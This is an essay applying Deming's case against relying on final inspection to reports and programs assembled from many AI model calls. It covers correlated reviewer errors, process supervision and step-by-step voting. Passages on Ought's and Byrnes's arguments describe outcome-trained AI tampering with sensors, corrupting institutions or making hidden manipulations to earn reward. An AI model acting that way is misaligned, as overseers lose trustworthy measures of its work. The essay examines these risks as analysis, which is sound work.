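# Final inspection versus building quality into the process for decomposed AI output

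## What decomposed AI output is and the two ways to assure it

Decomposed AI output is a report, program or analysis that a system assembles from pieces produced by many separate calls to an AI model. Each piece, called a *fragment*, comes from one model call or one agent (a model that uses tools in a loop), which does not see the whole. The joined result is the *assembled product*. Whoever runs the system can check the assembled product for faults or control how the fragments are produced. Manufacturers argued over the same choice long before language models existed. The statistician W. Edwards Deming took the best-known position when he told managers, in the third of his fourteen points, to stop depending on inspection for quality.

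Developers split tasks because a single model often handles long ones badly. Its accuracy tends to drop as its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once, fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) tested an open model on reconciling ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. A chain of fresh agents, each handling five transactions and leaving a note for the next, beat a single agent at all three lengths. Developers also split tasks to cover more ground. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with parallel helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own research evaluation. It also reports that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a chat does.

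### From one task to many fragments

The work starts with a planner, usually itself a model, which divides the request into subtasks and notes which of them must wait for others. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the planner does this from the request alone, before the system picks any workers. The planner in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) keeps revising its plan, dividing a dependent subtask only after the results that subtask needs have come back and running whatever is ready in parallel. Both designs need subtasks that a worker can finish alone, and the planner prompt in *Sherlock* (2025) specifies subtasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easy to execute by a single agent".

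A worker then receives its subtask, its tools and perhaps a summary of earlier results. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a coding system at the software company Cursor whose workers are "unaware of the larger system". When a worker finishes, it returns its work or a summary of it. This passing of work from one agent to another is called a *handoff*, and information can be lost at that point. Finally, ordinary code or another model call joins the pieces. In *DIG to Heal* (2026), a merge succeeds when all the pieces are complete and structurally compatible, even if their contents are false or contradict each other.

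Neither the workers nor the planner is well placed to vouch for the combined result. A worker has only its own piece, so it can't tell whether another worker has covered the gap beside it. The planner has the instructions it gave, but usually only summaries of what came back. Anthropic's early research system had this problem when its lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others repeated each other's searches on current supply chains. Each of the three could have produced sound work on the subject it picked, because the fault was in how the work was divided, which no subagent could see.

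The most likely candidate is the model that writes the final text, since it reads everything the workers return. It can detect contradictions between fragments. But it reads condensed findings, and it doesn't see when a worker skips a page or misreads a clause. It could read the sources itself, though the system would then lose much of what it gained by splitting the task.

### Final review, process supervision and the mixtures

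*Final review* is a check of only the assembled product, by a person, a model or a test suite. The reviewer may know what the product is for and what it must contain, but does not see the logs, the separate fragments or the instructions to the workers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something close to this. In most conditions, an AI reviewer got a finished tutorial, script or piece of code in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it. One model wrote all thirty items from fixed prompts, so the experiment bears on reviewing finished work in general and only indirectly on work assembled from the output of a team of agents.

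*Process supervision* is checking or controlling how fragments are specified, produced and handed on while the work is under way. Anthropic did this at the specification stage by teaching its lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anchan and Sen's mathematical model does it at the handoff, where a verifier checks each step before the next agent receives it and a detected failure triggers one retry. A verifier at a handoff still inspects output, only earlier than a final inspection would, whereas better instructions prevent some faults from arising. The term covers both, so a claim that Deming supports "checking the process" is ambiguous.

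Many working systems combine final inspection with checks during the process. Anthropic's lead agent reads the results it gets back and decides whether to commission more research, and a separate agent later goes through the report and attaches a source to each claim. The company's evaluations also covered both product and process. A model acting as judge scored the reports for accuracy and completeness, and scored whether the agents had used the right tools a reasonable number of times. *HTN-Orchestrate* combines the two differently. If the budget runs out before the task is resolved, the framework writes up the evidence it has and lists the requirements it could not settle, so a final reviewer can see what the process left unresolved. Such systems can be classified by what evidence the checker may examine and whether the check comes early enough to change the work.

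"Process" and "outcome" also have an older use in AI, for ways of training a model. The textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps:

R_out = 1 if the final answer is correct, else 0

R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each of T steps

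Outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a verifier exists, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards give more guidance, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if poorly specified. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between models that judge only final answers and models that assess steps or whole trajectories. It also covers the use of process reward models after training to guide a model's reasoning, so the distinction is not perfectly clear-cut.

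The research organisation Ought (2022) applied the distinction to whole systems, with an AI adviser on business decisions as one example. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges sound in advance. An adviser in between would use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among actions that look equally sensible. The dispute over decomposed output is mainly about supervising work as it is done. A firm that rents access to a model can quickly rewrite the model's instructions and add checks, but it usually cannot control the rewards used to train the model.

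### Recall, escape and shared failure

A *defect* is a fault in a fragment, or in how fragments fit together, that makes the product fail its purpose. A check's *recall* is the share of existing defects it finds. An *escape* is a defect that passes every check and reaches the user. If a final reviewer has a recall of 0.9 and the product has 100 defects, the reviewer finds 90, and the other 10 escape unless another check catches them.

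That sum is correct only if the reviewer does as well on this producer's mistakes as on anyone else's. Often it won't, because the producer and reviewer tend to make some of the same mistakes, and the review misses them. Such a mistake is called a *shared failure*. For example, a model that reads "biennial" as "twice a year" when it writes a fragment will probably read the word the same way when it reviews the report, and find nothing wrong.

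Anchan and Sen put a number on the effect. Let q be the reviewer's recall and let ρ be the probability that producer and reviewer share the cause of a given failure. The *effective recall* is then

q_eff = q × (1 − ρ)

With q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Of the 100 defects, 50 come from a shared cause, and the reviewer misses all of them. It catches nine-tenths of the other 50, which is 45, so 55 escape in total. Anchan and Sen wrote the formula for a verifier at a handoff, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the check sits. They suspect that ρ is lower for a reviewer with a fresh context than for an agent checking its own work midway, but they call this hypothesis plausible but not established.

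The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always leads to a miss. It can also result in double counting. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that a verifier must be tested on errors made by the model it will check, because it can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching that model's errors. Recall measured this way already includes the overlap, so the discount should be applied only to recall measured on planted or third-party errors.

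How large is the overlap in practice? I can't be read off any single study, but two give a sense of it.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six small open models wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying whether each answer was the model's own or came from one of the other five. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was the model's own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. Using a different model as reviewer may still help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models overlapped more. Neither result is a value of ρ, so the 0.5 remains an illustration.

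The 0.9 is generous, given that average recall ranged from 20% to 40% across the ten review conditions when Song planted 150 errors in the thirty items. An automatic matcher scored the reviews without a manual audit, and it may have undercounted the errors some reviewers found. The reviewers were models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't catch the defects they all miss. In the calculation above, a second identical reviewer would catch four or five of the five remaining ordinary defects and none of the 50 shared ones. Han proves more generally that if a family of verifiers never catches some share of the errors, reliability levels off below 100% no matter how many checks the developer adds.

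### An invented example: 200 fragments

Suppose a company needs a report on whether it complies with a data-protection law. The planner splits the report into 200 fragments, and a separate model call writes each one from a single source document, such as a contract, a policy or a system log. Suppose also that each fragment has a 1% chance of containing a defect.

On average the report then holds two defective fragments. If defects strike independently, the chance that it holds none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. Final review improves on that by an amount that depends heavily on shared failure, assuming that someone correctly repairs every defect the reviewer finds:

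| Check on the report | Average number of escapes | Chance of no escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 13% |
| Final review, recall 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Final review, effective recall 0.45 | 1.1 | 33% |

These figures rest on two simplifications. First, the 1% counts faults inside fragments but not faults in how they fit together, which makes the report look safer than it would be. For example, one fragment may state that the company deletes customer records after 30 days, and another may describe a backup that keeps them for a year. Both are faithful to their documents, but a report that concludes from the first that the company complies is wrong. Second, the figures assume that defects are independent, but a badly worded instruction that goes to all 200 calls could spoil dozens of fragments at once. If each fragment's chance of a defect stays at 1%, this clustering doesn't change the averages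 in the table. It makes a clean report more likely, but the reports that do go wrong contain more defects.

### A good product and an answerable one

The debate over final review often merges two questions. One is whether the product is good, meaning free of defects that would make it fail its purpose. The other is whether anyone can explain why its content is as it is, show what its claims are based on, and find the cause of any error. The compliance report has a 13% chance of being free of defects without any checking, but even then nobody could tell a regulator why the 140th fragment reads as it does. A company might also publish a false statement despite being able to trace it to the exact call and document behind it.

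After Anthropic released its research agents, users complained that the agents were missing obvious information. The complaints showed that the output was bad, but the developers couldn't see whether bad queries, poor sources or failing tools were to blame. They could diagnose the failures only after they added full tracing of what the agents did.

Song's paper raises both questions. While auditing the session records, Song found a run in which 92% of the reviewers' findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not have found this from a table of scores, and excluded the run because its origin was uncertain. The remaining baseline records lack the raw model output, so Song describes them as unverified, though the numbers may be correct. AI tools also drafted substantial parts of the paper's text, and Song reviewed the final version and took full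 responsibility for it.

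## Deming's case against relying on final inspection

Deming began teaching his methods in Japan in 1950 and later condensed his advice to managers into fourteen points. The third, as worded in the Deming Institute's *Fourteen Points*, is to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to remove the need for inspection "on a mass basis" by making the product well from the start. Deming objected to managers who know their process turns out bad work and count on inspectors to catch it, but he was not telling them to stop inspecting.

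Deming backed the point with a remark by Harold F. Dodge: "You can not inspect quality into a product." People often take the words for Deming's own, but he credited Dodge in *Out of the Crisis*, as Hunter points out in *Inspection is too late*. Dodge still saw a use for inspection, and with Harry Romig he published tables that factories use to decide how many items to draw from a batch and when to reject the batch. In their 1944 book of these tables, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Harold F. Dodge*, they wrote that quality control works most efficiently "by getting at causes".

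### Sorting the output leaves the process alone

In *Out of the Crisis*, as quoted by the Deming Institute, Deming called inspection to improve quality "too late, ineffective, costly". According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, he also described it as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". When a machine drills a hole off centre, the factory has paid for the metal, labour and machine time before an inspector measures the part. The inspector can pass it, scrap it or send it back for rework, but none of these changes the machine, so the next batch will contain about as many bad holes.

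Lateness would matter less if inspectors caught everything. Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, argued that the verdict on an item too often depends more on the inspection than on the production. A slightly strict inspector is strict about every item he handles, so his errors pile up in one direction instead of cancelling out. If a team shares n items equally, with g items per inspector, the variance of its estimate of the defect rate is

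Var = (σ² / n) × [1 + (g − 1) × r]

Here σ² is the variance between items, and r is the correlation between results from the same inspector. With r = 0.04 and g = 51, the bracket equals 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3, so even this weak correlation triples the variance. Deming thought that factories seldom trained their inspectors well enough to get r as low as 0.04. If a single reviewer with the same r judged all 200 fragments of the hypothetical compliance report, the variance would be almost nine times as large.

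Supervision can remove much of this. In an example that Deming wrote with Morris Hansen, four inspectors judged the condition of buried gas pipe at points across a large network. At 29 control holes, all four worked independently so that their supervisor could compare their judgments and retrain anyone who had drifted. Differences between the inspectors added nothing detectable to the variance. But the comparison could not have exposed an error that all four made, and such a comparison would also miss a failure that AI models share.

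Deming did not expect automatic testing to solve the problem either, because changing the apparatus can alter the results, just as changing the inspectors can. *Agent Capsules* (2026) gives an AI example. Its two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, each scored consistently when given the same output seven times. But on a nearly identical pair of outputs, Opus gave 0.725 and GPT-4o gave about 0.90. The system's quality floor was 0.75, so the choice of judge could decide whether the work passed.

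Most estimates of how many defects human inspectors find when they examine every item are second-hand. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* attributes a figure of 87% to the quality engineer Joseph Juran, whose formula measures recall, the share of actual defects that inspectors find. A speaker in IndustryWeek's *Quality Words from Dr. Deming* cites a report that put the figure at 75%.

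### Common causes and special causes

In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, a keynote speech to a conference in New Delhi, Deming (1971) divided the sources of defects into two kinds. A *special cause* belongs to one worker, machine or occasion, and the worker can usually find and correct it. A *common cause* belongs to the system and affects everyone working in it. Poor light, unsuitable materials and badly written instructions are common causes, and only management can remove them.

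Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, illustrated the difference with a small shoe manufacturer whose operators kept stopping to rethread their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests traced it to the cheap thread he had been buying. The lost machine time had cost him hundreds of times what he saved. No operator could have fixed this by sewing more carefully, and an inspector at the end of the line would have learned only that some shoes were bad.

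The 1971 speech illustrates the point with a chart of the percentage of defective items in one week's output from each of 20 operators doing essentially the same job. The points scatter around 2%, no more widely than chance would produce. Deming concluded that the 20 operators together formed a stable process whose capability was 2% defective.

Suppose that each operator made 1,000 items. The average is then 20 defective items, and the usual control limits lie three standard deviations on either side:

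20 ± 3 × √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 20 ± 13

An operator's count of anywhere from 7 to 33 defective items is therefore not evidence of a special cause. Among 20 equally good operators, luck alone would typically produce a lowest count of about 12 and a highest of about 28. A manager who rewarded the operator with the lowest count and reprimanded the one with the highest would be responding to luck. The reprimand could also make the process more variable, because a conscientious operator who thinks he is at fault will start adjusting a process he should leave alone. Management can either find and reduce the common causes of defects or accept a 2% defect rate.

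Even a skilled worker cannot lower a statistically stable defect rate by trying harder. Deming described a worker who placed stencils for printing the figures on dials. Her manager insisted that she knew her job and that every dial she spoiled could have been a good one. But her weekly defect count was stable, so the manager could only accept the rate or redesign the operation.

Deming attributed 85% of trouble to common causes in 1975 and later, in a passage that the Deming Institute quotes, 94%. Both figures were estimates from his own experience, and one of his worked examples gives a lower one. He analysed 617 mistakes by 150 truck drivers and attributed about half of them to the system. Seven drivers made 12 or more mistakes each, more than chance would explain, and accounted for another 18%. Even these seven had unusually hard routes or unusually high mileage. Likewise, if one AI worker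 makes far more errors than the rest, the documents it received should be checked first.

### Defects that move from stage to stage

Factories make most products in stages, and a worker who receives a bad part will pass on a bad part however well he does his own job. Deming called the multiplicative effect of these inherited defects "astounding". For example, if every stage spoils 2% of the good work that reaches it and no stage repairs anything, about 82% is still good after ten stages (0.98^10). After twenty stages, only 67% is good, so the final inspector faces a defect rate of about a third even though each stage spoils just 2%.

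Deming's alternative to relying on final inspection was quality assurance at each step. He cautiously mentioned two ways to arrange it. A company could pay the operator to throw out defective material, or pay him to correct it and charge the previous operator. Either way, somebody examines the part between stages, so the 1971 speech supports checks at handoffs as well as better instructions. He later gave a cost-based rule for deciding when to inspect parts.

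Chains of AI agents seem to behave similarly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited. An AI chain can also do worse than the calculation above, because the receiving agent may build on a false statement and widen its consequences at each step, whereas a badly drilled part usually stays one bad part.

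### What inspection is still for

Deming's own chart depends on inspection, since someone had to count the defective items. In the 1971 speech, he asked for speedy feedback from inspection to the worker, sampling rules for accepting or rejecting batches, and work to make inspection itself more reliable. Hunter writes that inspection results are useful for seeing whether a process has gone out of control and whether an attempt to improve it has worked. Deming also mocked a company that had reduced its recorded defects by eliminating eight of its ten inspectors, since the defects would still reach customers, who would return the product.

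tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), an informal post, makes a similar case for AI. A team that reviews only what looks suspicious doesn't know its defect rate, and so won't notice if the rate doubles. Random samples would provide the number. They would not improve the work, and Deming said as much about sampling in factories.

Colleagues tend to quote Dodge's remark at software testers, who have their own complaint about it. DevelopSense's *You Can't Inspect Quality Into a Product* (2025) accepts the remark but calls it banal, because examining a patient doesn't improve her health either, but doctors should still do it. On this view, a test is a diagnosis, and its value depends on whether someone acts on the result.

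Factories kept final testing even after they accepted Deming's third point. In *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, Baudin (2012) observed that the best car makers still test every engine before assembly and have people inspect the paint. He added in 2018 that the main purpose of inspection in the car industry had changed from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

Baudin also notes that Deming's book makes an exception for some products, including integrated circuits. Nobody knew how to build the quality into these, so makers had to sort the output. Text from a language model may well belong in this group. Developers can reduce how often a model misreads a clause, but nobody knows how to write a prompt that eliminates the error. A defender of final review could therefore accept everything Deming wrote about car parts and still insist on sorting. But chip makers have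 automatic testers that give consistent results when properly calibrated, while the AI reviewers in Song's experiment missed most of the planted errors.

### Shared faults among AI workers

Deming said in 1971 that his principles hold just as well for work done wholly by machine. Several of the common causes he listed have a close counterpart in decomposed AI work:

| Common cause in a factory | Counterpart in AI work | Who can change it |
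|---|---|---|
| Poor instruction | A vague prompt that goes to every worker | Whoever writes the prompts |
| Unsuitable raw materials | Outdated or badly scanned source documents | Whoever selects the sources and search tools |
| Unsuitable machines | A model that misreads long tables | Whoever chooses the model |
| Mixing output from production lines that run at different levels | Fragments that use different units or definitions | Whoever divides the task and joins the results |

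An AI worker can't change any of these. It also lacks the control that Deming's operators had over special causes. An operator with a badly set tool can reset it and do better the next hour, but a model call that received a corrupted file ends, and the developer has to deal with the file. The right repair still depends on the type of cause. A special cause such as the corrupted file requires a good copy and one new call, while a common cause requires a change that affects every call. A developer who rewrites the shared prompt after each bad fragment risks making the same mistake as an operator who keeps adjusting a stable machine.

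Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes an extreme case, a prototype that turned shift logs from industrial sites into structured summaries. The engineering team reports that every summary was well-formed but none met the data contract, the agreed list of sections that other systems needed. When every output fails in this way, no particular model call is to blame. A reviewer could have rejected each summary without making the next one any more likely to pass.

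Most shared faults are less obvious, and researchers look for them by counting how often several workers fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often all three observers of a teammate were wrong in 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Copies of one model failed together far more often than independent workers would. Most of the excess came from difficulty, because some teammates were hard for every copy to read. A statistical model that included only this difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing different models removed the rest of the excess but left the shared difficulty. Both parts are common causes in Deming's sense. A developer can address the part that comes from using one model by changing the model, but the shared difficulty remains until someone makes the subtask easier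 or supplies better information.

Prompts also affect how closely errors coincide. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) assigned one model the roles of advocate, domain expert and sceptic. On all six datasets, the errors of the advocate and the expert were strongly correlated, at 0.67 to 0.93, where 1 means they always err together. The sceptic's correlation with the advocate fell to 0.29 on one dataset but reached 0.98 on another. Even where the sceptic erred independently, the other two could settle the answer because the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could object.

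Developers sometimes hope to overcome shared faults by having more workers do the same subtask. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), named after a factory target of 3.4 defects per million, proposes that several agents work on each subtask and reach a consensus. Its formula for the resulting error rate is

P = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × P_ind

Here p is the error rate of one agent, ρ is the probability that all the agents succeed or fail together, and P_ind is the error rate of the vote if they err independently. Adding agents reduces only P_ind. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the first term alone is 0.005, or 5,000 defects per million. To reach the target of 3.4 per million, ρ would have to be below 0.00007. The paper claims that its method can meet the target with a ρ of about 0.99, but the formula then gives an error rate of about 4.95%, barely better than one agent's 5%.

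Only whoever runs the system is in a position to remove a common cause, and even they may not be able to. Switching suppliers helps somewhat, since Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that errors still overlap between providers. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried several interventions against correlated errors and related problems, but they did not reduce the underlying risk. A firm that rents its model is like a shoe manufacturer who finds that the thread is bad and that every shop sells something similar. In that situation, Deming advised knowing the capability of the process and promising no more than it can deliver.

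Several writers have applied Deming to AI, mostly in informal pieces that argue by analogy and offer little measurement. *From Shift Left to No Dev*, a blog post, argues that fast coding agents make built-in quality more necessary. Chapman, in a newsletter on Deming, treats the failures of AI agents as a management problem. Drechsel (2026), in the trade-magazine column *Reengineering Quality for the AI Era*, calls the lessons of Deming and his contemporaries the foundation for the next generation of quality management. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium community site, makes the boldest claim. It treats adversarial testing and output filters as inspection and argues that developers should act on the model's internal state instead. The post promotes its author's product and contains no test results. A reader replied in April 2026 that mature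 high-risk industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight, which is closer to what Baudin saw in car factories.

### Products that a system makes only once

The main objection to applying Deming's method to AI is that it needs a series of results from the same job. Deming wrote that a process has a measurable capability only when it is in statistical control, meaning its results vary at random around a steady level. Nobody can establish that from one result, or from twenty results of twenty different jobs.

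Some AI work comes in a series. *Retire the Verify Button*, another blog post, applies the third point to local news summaries produced daily for hundreds of postcodes in Mumbai. A person can't check them all, and because they are so alike, a chart of their defects would be meaningful. At the other extreme, a team of agents may write a new program, with each agent building a different part. Its defects can be counted, but there is no earlier program of the same kind for comparison.

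The invented compliance report falls somewhere between. Its 200 fragments come from one prompt, so they form a loose series, though contracts and system logs are not really interchangeable. There are also too few defects to show much about the process. With an average of two per report, the upper control limit is 2 + 3 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 6.2, so only seven or more would signal a special cause. If the defect rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a report would have seven or more defects only about 11% of the time. The company would usually need several reports to notice the change, and it would have to find the defects before it could count them.

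AgentSPC's *Statistical process control for AI*, a vendor's blog post, asserts that the mathematics of control charts applies directly to language models. It also advises users to collect a new baseline whenever they update the model or revise the prompt. A team that does either every few weeks may never have a long enough baseline to use.

Large engineering projects are probably a better comparison than car parts. Inspectioneering's *The Inspection Paradox* (2020), written from the perspective of a buyer of fabricated equipment, acknowledges that inspection doesn't weld steel or extrude pipe. It argues that inspection is valuable because it assures the buyer that the equipment meets its specification. Someone buying a single pressure vessel can't wait for the fabricator's defect rate to settle, so they have good reason to examine the vessel.

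The distinction between common and special causes is still useful without a chart. The shoe manufacturer only had to notice that every machine had the same trouble and then run a few tests. A developer who finds the same term misread in ten fragments can suspect the prompt or the model for a similar reason.

Developers can also create the missing series by running the system repeatedly on practice tasks. *AgentDevel* (2026) does this to improve a single agent. It runs each version on a fixed set of development cases, records the output and the steps that led to it, and applies automatic tests where they exist. A critic model that can't see how the agent works then describes the visible defects, and a later step diagnoses their causes. The paper compares this separation to inspection in manufacturing. The same approach could measure the defect rate of a prompt or a way of dividing a task before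 anyone uses it on a one-off job. That rate would apply to the job only as far as the practice cases resemble it, and a company is likely to have few good practice cases for a task it has never done.

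## The case for supervising how each fragment is made

A company doing a task for the first time has no defect rate, and it may have no result to check either. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought based their 2022 case for process-based systems on tasks like this, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades or advising a government on policy, where gathering data on outcomes is expensive or impossible. A supervisor can still judge whether each step is the right thing to do, given what people know at the time.

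Engineers already trust some products because of how they were made. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which its builders expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. A more ordinary example is a review of the research on iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks each one for relevance, trial design and risk of bias. Only the papers that pass go into the summary, and if none pass, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again. Someone who reads only the summary may find it just as convincing if the reviewer didn't throw out the weak trials.

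The invented compliance report is a milder case. Its real outcome is whether a regulator finds a breach, which may happen in three years or never. A final reviewer can give a verdict the same afternoon, but this is a prediction and can be wrong.

### Systems that learn what passes

Ought's other argument is about systems trained on results. Developers can't specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would object to if we understood them", so they train on a proxy that doesn't fully separate what is good from what looks good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work, training will eventually push it to do so. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope to avoid this by building systems from components whose roles people understand, each judged on how well it fills its own role.

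Most firms that assemble reports don't train their models, so the argument applies to them in a weaker form. A firm that reruns its system until the final reviewer finds nothing wrong selects for whatever satisfies the reviewer. With the earlier figures of 200 fragments, a 1% defect rate and an effective recall of 0.45, about two-thirds of the reports that passed would still contain a defect.

Ought concedes that the history of machine learning favours training on outcomes. Researchers in computer vision and language processing started with structured systems, but models trained end to end on results replaced them. End-to-end training is hard to resist because it nearly always improves the chosen metric, though the system's parts gradually stop meaning anything on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected firms to find it hard to go back, so they wanted methods for supervising process to be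 ready early. A commenter on their post asked why anyone maintaining such a system would turn down a better score, and thought cost was a likelier reason to keep separate parts, since many products can share a general-purpose component and split the expense of training it.

### What counts as supervising a step

Advocates of process-based supervision mean at least two different things by it, which Byrnes (2023) separated in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. Byrnes at first found the idea "almost a shell game". Suppose an AI has to find a way to make cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks, prints a first step, thinks again and prints a second. The printed steps look like a process that people can supervise, but each is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw.

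As Byrnes reads it, Ought's version limits how much opaque computation goes into each step. Karnofsky's version sets no such limit. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes process-based systems as ones that people reward for plans they approve of, and rarely or never for results. In Byrnes's account, the AI may brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, as long as it has no contact with people or the internet meanwhile. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Auditors examine a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Each audit produces a training signal that affects only the thinking done since the previous step, so training never rewards the AI for the results of its actions.

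Applied to a team of agents, Ought's version would favour fragments small enough for a person to see what each one is for. Karnofsky's version doesn't specify a size and would put the check just before an agent acts, for instance before it changes a live database.

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version solves the problem it addresses, in which an AI gets away with small manipulations, earns rewards for them and grows bolder. He doubts that it would stop an AI that had acquired a bad goal without ever acting on it. He also expects it to make an AI much less capable, because the AI would care only about how its next step looks to an auditor. If a step makes sense only in light of everything learned so far in the project, an auditor would have to do nearly as much work as the project took to appreciate it. Byrnes has in mind a kind of future AI that learns by planning and trial and error,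 and he warns that his opinions may not apply to language models.

The auditor's difficulty still arises in decomposed work. Someone who examines the 140th fragment of the compliance report can see whether it matches its contract, but will find it much harder to tell from that fragment whether the planner should have put a different question in the contract.

The best-known early evidence for step-by-step feedback came from training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models, which score another model's work. One was trained on feedback on final answers and the other on feedback on every step. OpenAI generated many solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring solution. The model trained on steps selected solutions with the right answer more often, and its lead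 grew as the number of solutions increased.

OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The comparison is also an imperfect fit for this dispute, because the reward model chose among finished solutions with their working written out. A defender of final review could therefore cite it as a way to train a better final reviewer.

### MAKER: one step per call

Ought's programme depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this to its limit with MAKER, a system that gives each model call a single step.

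They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Earlier researchers had found that leading reasoning models could usually manage five or six disks but almost never more. Even an agent that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes on 20 disks, and its chance of making none is effectively zero.

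Final inspection can't fix a process like that. A short program could replay the moves and reject the list, but the next list would be bad too. The system would have to return to the first wrong move, correct it and continue from there, which means checking the work while it is under way.

MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. A model call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
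2. The system discards the reply if it exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.
3. Each valid reply is one vote. Replies support the same candidate only if they match exactly.
4. Voting ends when one candidate has k more votes than any other, and the winning position goes to the next call.

Let p be the probability that a valid reply is correct. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. If votes are independent and p is above 0.5, the probability that the correct answer wins the vote is

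P_step = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote does:

P_task = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Solving for k gives the smallest lead that achieves a target probability t, rounded up to a whole number:

k_min = ⌈ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) ⌉

When s is large, t^(−1/s) − 1 is close to −ln(t)/s, so k_min grows only with the logarithm of s. If each reply has a 1% chance of being wrong and the target is a 95% chance of a perfect result, a thousand steps need a lead of 3, a million need 4, and a billion need 6. On the 20-disk puzzle, raising the lead from 3 to 4 would increase the chance of a perfect solution from about 34% to 99%.

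The expected cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. Larger fragments cost far more, at least if the system still votes on whole replies. If each call made 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct. By the paper's formula, the total cost would then be roughly 17,000 times that of single-move calls.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model, with a lead of 3. They first had it answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without error.

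One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The sample replies printed in the paper include two wrong candidates with the same mistake. In both, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of that peg. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the exact-match rule counted the two replies as separate candidates. If the positions had been written the same way, the votes for the wrong move would have been counted together, making it harder to outvote.

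Meyerson and colleagues discard malformed replies, which developers often write code to repair. They treat bad formatting and excessive length as signs that the model got confused earlier in its reply. In their data, the error rate was around one in a thousand for short replies and about 10% for replies longer than 700 tokens. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they had a larger effect on the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been at most one or two such steps in the whole run, but there were many more when the system repaired bad formatting and allowed long replies. The stricter rules removed some of these shared failures without checking whether any answer was correct.

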